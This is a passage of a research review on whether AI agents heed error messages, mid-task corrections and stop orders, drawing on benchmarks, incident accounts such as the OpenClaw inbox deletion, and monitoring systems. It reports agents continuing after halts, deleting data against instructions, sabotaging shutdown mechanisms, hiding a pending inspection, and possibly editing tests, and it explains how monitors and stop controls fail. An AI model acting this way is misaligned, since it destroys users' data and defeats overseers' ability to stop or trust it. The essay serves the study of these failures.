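`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null"`

The name of each cache folder was supposed to replace `$1`. Because the agent had used double quotes, the outer shell replaced `$1` with an empty string before the search for folders began. This left an instruction to delete everything from the top of the file system down.

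The command ran under the web server's account, which normally can't delete most system files, so it should have produced many "permission denied" errors. These would have come too late to save the first files, but they would have exposed the mistake. The agent couldn't see them because the command included `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages and which programmers often add to keep output short. GPT-5's silent search for the repository in the terminal runs had a similar effect.

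Neither agent neglected feedback as defined here, because the contradicting message never entered its input. The user loses the files either way, but the distinction matters to developers, because a model trained to pay closer attention to errors would still miss those that its own commands discard.

### What incident reports cannot show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, but the larger problem is that the count doesn't give a rate without the number of runs and the share of cases that people report. If the 188 cases came from a million runs and people reported every case, agents cause damage about once in 5,300 runs. If they came from a billion runs and people reported one case in a hundred, the rate is about once in 53,000 runs.

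The rate at which agents neglect warnings would be even harder to obtain. Calculating it also requires knowing how often agents heeded a warning, and those runs produce no incident to report. A growing list of reported deletions might mean that agents neglect warnings more often, or only that more people use agents.

The people who write these reports also often have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, and Railway had customers to reassure. Madden argued that such disasters are failures of tools, not agents, on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools.

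An agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused the damage. A model asked why it did something writes new text from its input, which includes the question and the record of its earlier steps. It can give a fluent account of its motives even if those motives played no part in what it did. Crane treats the PocketOS agent's explanation as a confession that is now on the record, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, yet the only rule on destructive actions it quoted was about Git commands. Reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. Repeating the run several times with one thing changed, such as adding a confirmation request from Railway, would be better still.

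Sometimes users blame an agent for damage it didn't cause. One developer published a long investigation that blamed Claude Code for repeatedly destroying unsaved changes to a project. The developer later found that the cause was their own tool, which was running in the background and kept resetting the folder to match a remote copy. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the developer could have turned Claude off for ten minutes to see whether the problem stopped.

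## Whether agents accept corrections and stop orders in the middle of a task

A person who notices in time that an agent is going wrong can send it a correction or order it to stop. Either message arrives when the model is already following a plan. Corrections are easier to study because they change what counts as the right result, so a benchmark can check whether the agent used them.

### Changing a request during a web task

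*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called InterruptBench. It uses 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each task into a flawed opening request and a later message that fixes it. The later message is an addition, which supplies a missing detail; a revision, which corrects a wrong one; or a retraction, which removes an unnecessary condition.

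The agent first worked on the initial request without interruption. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of this run, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of tasks in which the agent met the corrected request without and with the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
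| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions are the best test of whether an agent used a message, because hardly any run met the corrected request without the revision. An agent that met it had almost certainly used the message. Retractions are a poor test because Opus solved 30% of those tasks without the message, although Zou and colleagues intended every message to be necessary. The extra condition being retracted therefore often made no difference to the answer.

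Opus failed 46% of the tasks even after a revision, but it may have used the revision in some of them and failed for other reasons. No agent in the experiment received the correct request from the start, so the number of tasks Opus would have failed anyway is unknown. Its 54% success rate is therefore roughly a lower limit on how often it used the revision.

In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the old route. New plans in Magentic-One's runs similarly kept a false belief, but here the outdated assumption was also stored in the web page. An agent that accepts a correction still has to find everything it has already done based on the old assumption.

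Opus did no worse when corrections came late. It succeeded in 47% of tasks when the correction came a fifth of the way through the run and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models cope worse with late corrections, but their table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 identical results on every site at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error. They also describe DeepSeek as losing track when a third correction arrived, but its success rate fell only from 21.2% to 20.6%, a difference of one task.

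### Requirements that arrive one at a time

More recent models also do worse when they learn the requirements gradually. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks and gave the full instructions to a second model, which played the user. It opened with a vague request, then inspected each version of the agent's code and asked for one change at a time. The researchers based its manner on the most common type of user in a collection of real coding sessions, a terse and exacting senior developer.

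Another condition had a neutral user, who explained the requirements when the agent asked. The table shows the share of tasks solved in each condition. Each task accounts for 1.3 percentage points.

| Model | Full instructions at the start | Neutral user | Exacting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
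| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The two best models' scores fell by roughly half with the exacting user, but most of that drop also occurred with the neutral user, who needed only about half as many messages. The drop seems to come more from having to learn the requirements through conversation than from receiving them as a long series of corrections. Some of it isn't the agent's fault, because the simulated user sometimes failed to mention a requirement that the tests checked.

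GPT-5.5 labeled 287 failed runs and could give each run more than one label. About a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements and another third for technical bugs. In one run labeled as forgetting a requirement, the user was extending Kombu, a Python library for passing messages between programs. The user asked the agent to make Kombu notify a program when that program stopped being the active receiver, and later asked for a command to promote another receiver by hand. The agent wrote the command, but using it didn't notify the program that had been replaced. The agent seems to have failed to apply the earlier instruction to new code, which is milder than dropping the instruction altogether.

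By the end of their runs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the stated goals on average, as judged by Sonnet 4.6. These agents therefore acted on most of what the user told them, though often with bugs. An agent can also miss corrections by finishing early, even if it ignores no messages. In most runs, Kimi K2.6 submitted its work after the first correction, so the user had no chance to send the rest.

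### Asking a running agent to halt

A correction leaves the agent with a task to finish, whereas a halt orders it to drop the task at once. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested halts on agents that were checking the health of a server. The agent had to report disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes, which typically took about four read-only commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions for automated agents to issue no further commands, report what they had done and return control to their operator. An agent counted as having stopped only if it ran no more commands.

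In half the trials, the notice came at the end of the command's output as an in-band signal, a message that reaches the agent inside tool output. In the other half, the same text appeared as a message in the conversation.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of the 40 trials. After the stop order, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the check. In their final reports, they mentioned all 20 stop orders given in the conversation but none of the 20 that appeared in tool output. They tended to finish the job before acknowledging the order, sometimes apologetically.

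The result does not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged 19 of 20 stop orders and stopped after 16, even though they arrived in tool output. It completed the check in all ten trials without a stop order, so it was not simply finishing early. GPT-4o mini, tested again in the same setup, stopped in none of 20 trials.

These models are old, the samples are small, and a single author designed the signal and ran the tests. GPT-4o mini stopped in none of its 20 trials, but its true stopping rate could be as high as 17%. The task was harmless, and an agent might respond differently to a halt signal if its next command would delete something.

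It isn't obvious that an agent should obey a stop order in tool output, since developers train models to treat such text as data rather than instructions. GPT-4o mini does follow some server notices, though. In a separate experiment, the server met each agent that connected with a notice asking automated agents to leave. GPT-4o mini left in 20 of 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11.

Munirathinam suggests that an agent leaves more easily before it has put any work into the task. Where each message appeared could also explain the difference. The notice on connection was most of what the agent had to read, whereas the halt came after figures the agent was looking for. Sending the halt in its own reply would help distinguish these explanations.

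### Delivery, noticing and compliance

The chance that a halt works is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{stop})=P(\text{delivered})\times P(\text{noticed}\mid\text{delivered})\times P(\text{complied}\mid\text{noticed}).$$

In these experiments, the harness put the halt in the model's input every time, so delivery was certain. Taking an acknowledgement as evidence that the model noticed, the other factors are:

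| Model and place of the halt | Noticed | Complied, if noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, tool output | 0 of 20 | unknown | 0% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 19 | 80% |

For Gemini, the formula gives $1\times 0.95\times 0.84=0.80$. If Gemini had noticed every halt and complied at the same rate, it would have stopped in 84% of trials. If it had complied with every halt it noticed, it would have stopped in 95%. For the OpenAI models, moving the halt from tool output to the conversation raised noticing from 0% to 100% but had no effect on stopping, because the models never complied. A developer who measured only whether agents acknowledge halts would have wrongly concluded that the change worked completely.

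Acknowledgement is an imperfect measure of noticing. A model could read a halt in tool output, treat it as untrusted text and not mention it, and would then be counted as not noticing. Because the measure comes from the agent's final message, a model that paid no attention to the halt until it wrote its summary would also get the same score as one that read the halt at once and decided to continue. Reading any reasoning written immediately after the halt would help distinguish the two.

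The formula also doesn't account for timing. A model reads new messages only between steps, so even a model that always complied could not have obeyed a stop order sent while the script was deleting the 48,000 files.

### Ending the loop without asking

Munirathinam also added a check to the harness that searched every tool result for the line marking a halt and, on finding it, ended the loop before the model could choose another action. In a simulated task, the check stopped all 120 runs across six models. Without the check, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) when they received the halt in tool output.

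Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28. The other five models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B) stopped in 8 of 100 runs, and none stopped in more than 5 of its 20. Claude Sonnet 5 is the newest model tested, so poor compliance isn't limited to models from 2024. Across all 120 runs, the agents carried out 195 actions after the halt arrived.

The 120 successes were guaranteed by design, as Munirathinam points out, because the loop cannot continue once the program has found the line. They show that the software worked with six models, but not how those models behave. The check never ended a run by mistake in 60 trials without a halt, but the tool output in those trials contained nothing that looked like one. In real use, a web page that quoted the line would presumably end the run too, because neither the model nor anything else would judge whether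 the halt was genuine. This could happen whether an attacker had put the line there or the page merely explained the standard.

An abrupt stop can also leave work half done. Munirathinam's standard therefore lets an agent complete the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state. The experiments were stricter, counting even one further command as disobedience. This difference didn't matter on a task that only read data, but an agent in the middle of moving a database might do less harm by running one more command than by stopping immediately.

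### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent that was deleting her email (her posts are reproduced on Willison's blog, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that users run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation, and according to Yue, the compaction lost her instruction.

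The agent then began deleting messages in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the computer and ended its processes there.

Two messages failed, probably for different reasons. Her original condition had reached the model, but compaction had removed it from the input by the time the agent started deleting. This was a failure of delivery rather than neglect.

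Yue's stop messages may have failed because of their wording, though this is an inference from OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw's harness can abort a run when it recognises a stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness previously recognised only `/stop` and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to match, so "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have triggered an abort, while "stop" on its own should have worked. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that". The harness now recognises all three of Yue's orders, which suggests that the developers had her messages in mind.

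Strict matching prevents a message like "stop using bullet points" from ending the run. But users then have to know the exact words that will stop the agent, and someone whose agent is deleting their inbox is unlikely to look them up.

If the harness does not recognise a message as a stop command, it treats it as an ordinary message to the model. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the program now passes such messages to the model at its next step by default, but other settings hold them until the run ends. If Yue's copy held her messages, the model never saw them during the deletions and delivery failed again, but if it passed them on, the model disregarded three orders in a row. Willison's description of her screenshot mentions no answer to her opening question, which makes it slightly more likely that the messages were held. The text that the model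 received would show which explanation is correct.

Accounts differ on how much email the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of emails, and Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

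The cause isn't entirely clear either, because losing the condition explains why nothing held the agent back but not why it went from suggesting deletions to making them. Yue told a commenter that she hadn't worked this part out, and that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Windows Central reports that the agent later admitted to violating her instruction. Like the apologies in other incidents, this is weak evidence, because the agent could by then have learned of the instruction from her complaints.

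Even if an agent recognises a stop order, its work may continue. According to OpenClaw, a message passed to the model during a run does not interrupt a tool call already under way. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a June fix for a bug that made `/stop` useless while a long `/compact` command was running. The official advice for ending a process that the agent has left running in the background is to ask the agent to kill it, which again depends on the agent's cooperation.

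Perez (2026) argues in the legal paper *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and that this is typical of agents. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and the models found no stop in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped an agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means and less often the legal authority. The 80% probably overstates how often stops are missing in general, since a system that someone halts in time may cause no incident to record.

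### Unnoticed, outweighed or resisted

An agent that keeps going after a halt has reached its model may have failed to notice it, given it less weight than the task, or worked against it. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What the agent does after the halt | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | continues as before and never mentions it | a more prominent message |
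| Outweighed by the task | mentions it, but finishes the task | less work remaining, or a clear rule that halts take priority |
| Resisted | takes new steps to prevent the stop | a control that the agent cannot reach |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini seem not to have noticed the halts in tool output that they never mentioned, although they may have dismissed them as data. When the halt was in the conversation, the models seem to have noticed it but given more weight to something else. Munirathinam attributes this to a drive to complete the task, which is plausible but untested. The models may instead have doubted the notice's authority, because it was written as though it came from the server and included no proof of who had sent it. Sending the halt with one command left to run and again with twenty left would test whether the remaining work matters. Varying the sender would test whether the models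 doubted the notice's authority.

None of these runs shows resistance. The best-known evidence for it comes from Schlatter and colleagues (2025). According to Munirathinam, they found that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their work, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. An agent that does this has noticed the warning, understood what it means for the task and changed its actions in response, so it isn't neglecting feedback. An agent that neglected the warning would have kept working and been shut down.

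An agent that overlooks a stop order does nothing to prevent the next one, and ending the loop that runs it will stop it. An agent that resists may look for the program that ends the loop and alter it if it has access. Making the stop order more prominent could even help a resisting agent by giving it earlier notice of what to disable. A low rate of neglect therefore doesn't guarantee that people can stop an agent.

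### What safe interruptibility means

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies what an agent learns from being interrupted. Its agents learn by reinforcement, repeatedly trying actions and favouring those that bring more reward. An operator can sometimes interrupt an agent by overriding its choice and forcing a different action. If interruptions lower the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid the situations in which they happen. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

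Whether an agent has this property can depend on how it learns. Suppose it takes an action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move its estimate of the action's value towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the new situation, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, even if the operator forced it.

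Suppose a robot can take a corridor or a longer route worth 6. Once it is in the corridor, continuing is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2, and an operator makes it turn back 60% of the time. Ignoring discounting and any reward along the way, Sarsa values the corridor at $0.4\times 10+0.6\times 2=5.2$. This is less than 6, so the robot learns to take the longer route, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values the corridor at 10, the value of continuing, so the robot keeps using it and the operator can still intervene. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that ordinary Sarsa is not, though it can be modified to be.

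This definition assumes that the interruption works, since the operator directly replaces the agent's action. It does not cover an agent that receives a written order and must decide whether to obey. The closest equivalent for a language model is a harness that ends the loop, which also bypasses the model's choice. Within a run, a model can learn to avoid such stops only from its notes and history, but training could have a lasting effect. If a developer rewards finished tasks but not interrupted runs, a model could learn to make interruptions less likely, for example by finishing before anyone checks.

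### Does neglect make agents harder to halt?

How much neglecting feedback makes an agent harder to stop depends on how the stop order reaches it. A stop order inside tool output has to go through the same steps as an error message, and an agent that skims the output for the figures it wants can miss both. Neglect plausibly makes agents harder to stop in this case, and the unacknowledged stop orders support that. When the order came in the conversation, the OpenAI models noticed it every time and still did not stop, so paying more attention to feedback would not have helped unless it also changed how they weighed the order against the task. Neglect makes no difference when the harness ends the loop.

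It's unclear whether the models that neglect errors also ignore halts, because the experiments on errors and those on halts mostly used different models and tasks. Munirathinam's tests give some reason to doubt that they do. GPT-4o mini always left when the server asked it to at the start, but never stopped when asked during a task. Gemini left in only 55% of trials but stopped in 80%. Since the models ranked in opposite orders on two similar requests from the same server, a model's response to error messages may not predict its response to halts very well.

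*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, in 1,072 simulated scenarios. Some scenarios contain misleading or contradictory records, while others test how the agent responds to monitoring, interruption and correction. A language model judged the agents' behaviour unsafe in 47.1% of all runs on average, and in more than 60% of those with misleading context. Comparing each model's scores on the two kinds of scenario would be a first test of whether agents that neglect feedback are also harder to correct or stop.

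Such a comparison would need care, because an agent that neglects evidence may be obeying a user. In one scenario, the agent had to prepare a status update for a building permit. A summary said that all inspections had passed, but the records showed that the building still needed another fire inspection. The agent opened the records and saw this. When the simulated user then pressed it to keep things moving, it reported no obstacle and closed the permit. An agent that disregards records to do what a person asks might well stop as soon as someone tells it to. Models that neglect evidence in this way more often could even comply better with stop orders.

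With only twelve models, a correlation between the two scores would also have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even one that large could arise because more capable models do better on both. An experiment within one model would avoid comparing models of different capability. The experimenter could lengthen the input, or fill the history with earlier mistakes, and measure how often the agent then responds to an error and how often it obeys a halt. If both rates fell together, the two failures would probably share a cause. If only the response to errors fell, work on neglected errors could make agents more reliable without making them easier to stop.

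## What makes agents act on feedback

Telling an agent to explore, or giving it more room to reason, makes it use more of the unexpected observations it receives, but it still ignores many of them. Developers have also tried training agents on mistakes, adding checks to the harness, and having a second model watch the run and step in.

### Training on mistakes

Agents trained mostly on successful runs get little practice at noticing failed steps. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how training for phone apps affects this ability by showing a model the screen before and after an action and asking whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. The general model InternVL2.5-8B recognised 51% of failed actions and 74% of successful ones. After ordinary training on app screens, which teaches skills such as finding buttons and reading text, it recognised only 22% of failures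 but 94% of successes. It had mostly learned to answer that the action had worked. With reflection exercises added to the training, including examples of failed actions, it recognised 94% of failures and 82% of successes.

That test closely resembled the added exercises, so success on whole tasks is better evidence. Wu and colleagues had few recorded mistakes to train on, so they made some from successful runs. In one method, a language model changed the goal so that a correct step became a wrong one, then wrote the reasoning of an agent that notices the mistake and goes back. In the other, they inserted an action that has no effect and added reasoning in which the agent notices that the screen hasn't changed. The second method targets the useless repeated clicks common in desktop agents.

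The model then practised in live apps. On the harder tasks, it succeeded 14.6% of the time without the artificial mistakes and 23.6% with them. When it also learned from corrected versions of its own mistakes during practice, its success rate reached 34.7%. Better recovery may explain only part of this last gain, because the corrections taught the model what to do after a mistake but also what it should have done instead, which helps it avoid mistakes rather than respond to them.

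*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* measures recovery more directly. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases in which an agent takes over a desktop task, most of them after an error. Agents succeed less often when more steps have passed since the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 34% when it took over five steps after.

The paper also introduces RoTS, a method for producing training data that builds a branching tree of runs for each task. On successful branches, it reruns the agent from steps where the agent seems likely to go wrong, to collect new mistakes. On failed branches, it looks for the wrong step and has a model attempt a recovery, using advice drawn from neighbouring runs. The trained agent sees the mistakes in the history but learns to imitate only the steps that other models judged correct.

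To compare sources of data, the researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps from different mixtures:

| Training data | Noticed the error at once | Completed the task in GUI-RobustEval | Completed ordinary OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's demonstrations, no recoveries | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| The same, with 10% people's recoveries | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| The same, with 10% agents' recoveries | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
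| Agents' runs only, with 10% recoveries | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on examples of people recovering from mistakes barely helped, probably because people make different mistakes from agents. The errors in existing training data tend to be slips that are visible immediately, whereas agents often choose a wrong plan that causes trouble only several steps later. The ag

errors in this experiment came from three other models, so a model can apparently learn from other models' mistakes.

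Raising the share of recoveries in the data from 10% to 30% lowered success on OSWorld from 21.4% to 14.8%, which was worse than with no recoveries. Even the final RoTS models sometimes reflected too much and wasted steps. Training an agent to look for mistakes can apparently make it doubt correct steps.

To recover from an error, an agent must also be able to fix it after noticing it. GPT 5.1 noticed errors about as often alone (34%) as when a small model, Jedi-7B, helped it operate the screen (35%). But when it took control one step after an error, it completed 17% of tasks alone and 44% with Jedi-7B. An agent that clicks in the wrong place will struggle to undo a mistake, even if it notices the mistake quickly. The larger RoTS model, trained on 800,000 steps, still failed two thirds of tasks when it took control five steps after the error.

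### Checks in the harness

A harness can make an agent check its work even if training did not. For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues had their annotator, Claude, judge which controls could have both detected the fault and acted on the affected part of the system, and pick the most direct control.

| Control | How it works | Could have reached | Most direct in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | a separate model reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
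| Task contract | the harness fixes the goal and its limits at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Environment re-check | the agent tests a belief before acting on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | the harness intervenes when the run makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Source tracking | the system stores no claim without its source | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests | a program checks the result | 21% | 8 runs |

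These figures are judgments, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. A control may also miss a fault it is in a position to catch. In 44 of the 95 runs, a check had already approved something it should have rejected. If an independent judge caught a third of the faults it was in a position to catch, it would prevent at most a quarter of the failures.

Re-checking a belief can take very little effort. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory, one command to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake before it wrote any pages. Choosing what to check is harder, because an agent makes many assumptions and most of them are right.

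A harness can also prevent a run from ending while tests fail. When the model writes its final message, the harness could run the tests, add any failures to the prompt and call the model again. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) reviewed coding methods and found that those using the code's structure or the results of running it often performed better. This is only an association, since the methods differ in many ways. This rule also needs tests that the agent cannot edit, because otherwise the agent may rewrite the test instead of fixing the code. If a test is faulty, the harness will keep rejecting a correct fix.

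At least one study has directly tested stall rules. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentGuard, a system that warns the agent when fixed rules detect an invalid action or a lack of progress. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentGuard raised the average score of agents built on Qwen3.5-9B from 0.170 to 0.258 out of 1. In one task, the warning ended a series of useless searches. In another, the agent correctly selected a product's options, but the page did not change. The same warning then led the agent to leave the page, and it bought the product without those options.

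Another possible remedy is to restore the agent to an earlier saved state (a checkpoint), which removes everything it wrote after adopting a false belief. Wang and colleagues report that returning to the point just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably repeat it. For example, if a manager agent had passed on a garbled question, the team would start again with the same question. In the other four runs, the fault had reached shared information that restoring one agent would not change. Checkpoints cannot detect faults, so something else has to decide when to use them.

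The judgment about plans may be too pessimistic, because a model doesn't always write the same plan twice. In the Blocksworld tests by Göbel and colleagues, fresh starts worked almost as well as feedback after every move. But restoring an agent would be harder if it had acted on the outside world, which agents did in almost none of these 95 runs. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat a payment it already made. Payment systems often recognise a duplicate because it matches the first request, but a model may write the second request differently.

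### A second model that watches the run

An outside monitor does not depend on the agent noticing its own mistake. Zhao and colleagues tested one on terminal runs. It was usually right when it flagged a run as locked in, but it missed most locked-in runs. Its median lead time was zero, so it typically gave no advance warning.

This is partly because Zhao and colleagues had the monitor judge whether lock-in had already happened. Before lock-in the correct answer was no, so even a perfect monitor would have given no advance warning. A monitor that looked for unchecked assumptions could warn earlier, though presumably with more false alarms.

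Giving the monitor the task's requirements helped it catch both ignored instructions and errors caused by a lack of skill. The share of skill errors it caught rose from 12% to 30%. Its false-alarm rate early in successful runs stayed at 2–3%, so it was not simply predicting that demanding tasks would fail.

False alarms can add up if the monitor checks a run repeatedly. With a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each check and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is

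$$1-(1-0.025)^{10}\approx 0.22.$$

Successive checks of one run are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a monitor that can end a run needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only sends the agent a note.

### Guidance during the run

Wink, a system at Meta, sends reminders to coding agents when they misbehave. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, first used a language model to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 runs by agents that Meta's engineers were using. The model found it in 29% of the runs, in the form of ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops, and repeated tool failures that the agent did not correct. Wink reads the run at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, it adds a reminder to the agent's input with advice on what to do instead. The engineer does not see the reminder.

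In runs where Wink intervened once, 90.9% of agents recovered, according to a language model that read the next 15 steps. In runs with several interventions, 79.1% did. These rates overstate Wink's effect because some agents would have recovered without it. Agents that fail to recover are also more likely to need a second intervention, so those that recovered are overrepresented in the single-intervention group.

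Nanda and colleagues also ran a 15-day controlled trial with Wink active for half of the live traffic. The failure rate of tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative drop of 4.2%. Token use per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These effects are real but small, partly because most sessions had no misbehaviour to correct. If engineers would otherwise have stepped in equally often in all sessions, and Wink affected only the 29% with a problem, they would have stepped in about 14% less often in those sessions.

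Guidance is itself feedback, so an agent can neglect it too. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of runs in which the agent had not recovered and found that it had ignored the guidance in 37% of them. In other runs, the guidance arrived after the agent had fixed the problem. Guidance about ignored instructions sometimes made the agent stop and ask the user, which protects the user's intent but takes up the user's time.

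Ji and colleagues' system, Sentry, also learns which advice works. If the agent issues an invalid command, Sentry shows it the required format and asks it to correct the command. If the agent is looping or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries and uses them to guide the next step. It then reads the following ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B did with different kinds of help.

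| Help | WebShop, average score | AppWorld, checks passed | SWE-bench Lite, tasks solved | Mind2Web Replay, steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% | 42.0% |
| AgentGuard | 0.258 | 25.1% | 22% | 45.0% |
| Wink | 0.264 | 27.6% | 18% | 37.0% |
| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% | 73.6% |

Sentry did best on all four benchmarks, though another system, AgentFixer, came close on Mind2Web Replay with 68.7%. Some of Sentry's gain comes from correcting invalid commands, which is much easier than getting an agent to change its approach. Agents recovered from 92.6% of invalid commands but only 64.0% of loops and stalls, and that second figure fell to 34.0% on SWE-bench Lite, where tasks are long.

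The best evidence that guidance itself helps comes from a comparison at 200 points where Sentry was about to give it. The researchers continued the run from each point once with guidance and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the guided runs and 33.5% of the unguided runs. The guided run's final score was higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and tied in 101. Chance probably explains some of the losses, since two runs from the same point can differ anyway, but it can hardly explain a split of 74 to 25.

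The timing of advice also matters, because advice that helps a stuck agent can distract one that is doing well. Keeping every lesson in the agent's input throughout the run lowered its WebShop score from 0.364 to 0.296, even though Sentry still supplied the relevant lessons after each failure. In a related example, an agent given general rules for recovering from mistakes found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

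Sentry's tests used only Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120b, so the leading models of late 2026 may need different help. A newer model can reduce one problem and still have another. At Meta, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in fewer runs than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%), but it got into loops in more runs (3.6% against 2.2%).

### When to wait

Desktop agents repair more than half of their errors themselves, so a system that reacts to every error will often interrupt a repair. When Ji and colleagues removed the step in which Sentry decides whether the agent needs help, the agent's WebShop score fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 it achieved without any help.

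Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, to decide which errors to leave alone. It receives the goal and up to five steps ending with the error, and it predicts whether the agent will repair the error unaided. Several classifiers, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, each give a score $p_j$ for the risk that the error will remain. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the same steps and gives its own verdict. Leaving out some scaling, ReCoF combines them as

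$$q=\sigma\Big(b+cs+\sum_j (w_j+s\,v_j)\,p_j\Big),$$

where $s$ is $1$ if the language model expects the error to remain and $-1$ if it expects a repair. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, $b$ depends on the agent's model, and ReCoF learns the other weights from past errors. The verdict therefore also changes how much each classifier counts. If $q$ is above a threshold set for the agent's model, ReCoF predicts that the error will remain.

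Duan and colleagues measured accuracy with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of predictions of an outcome that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of actual cases of that outcome that the system finds. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

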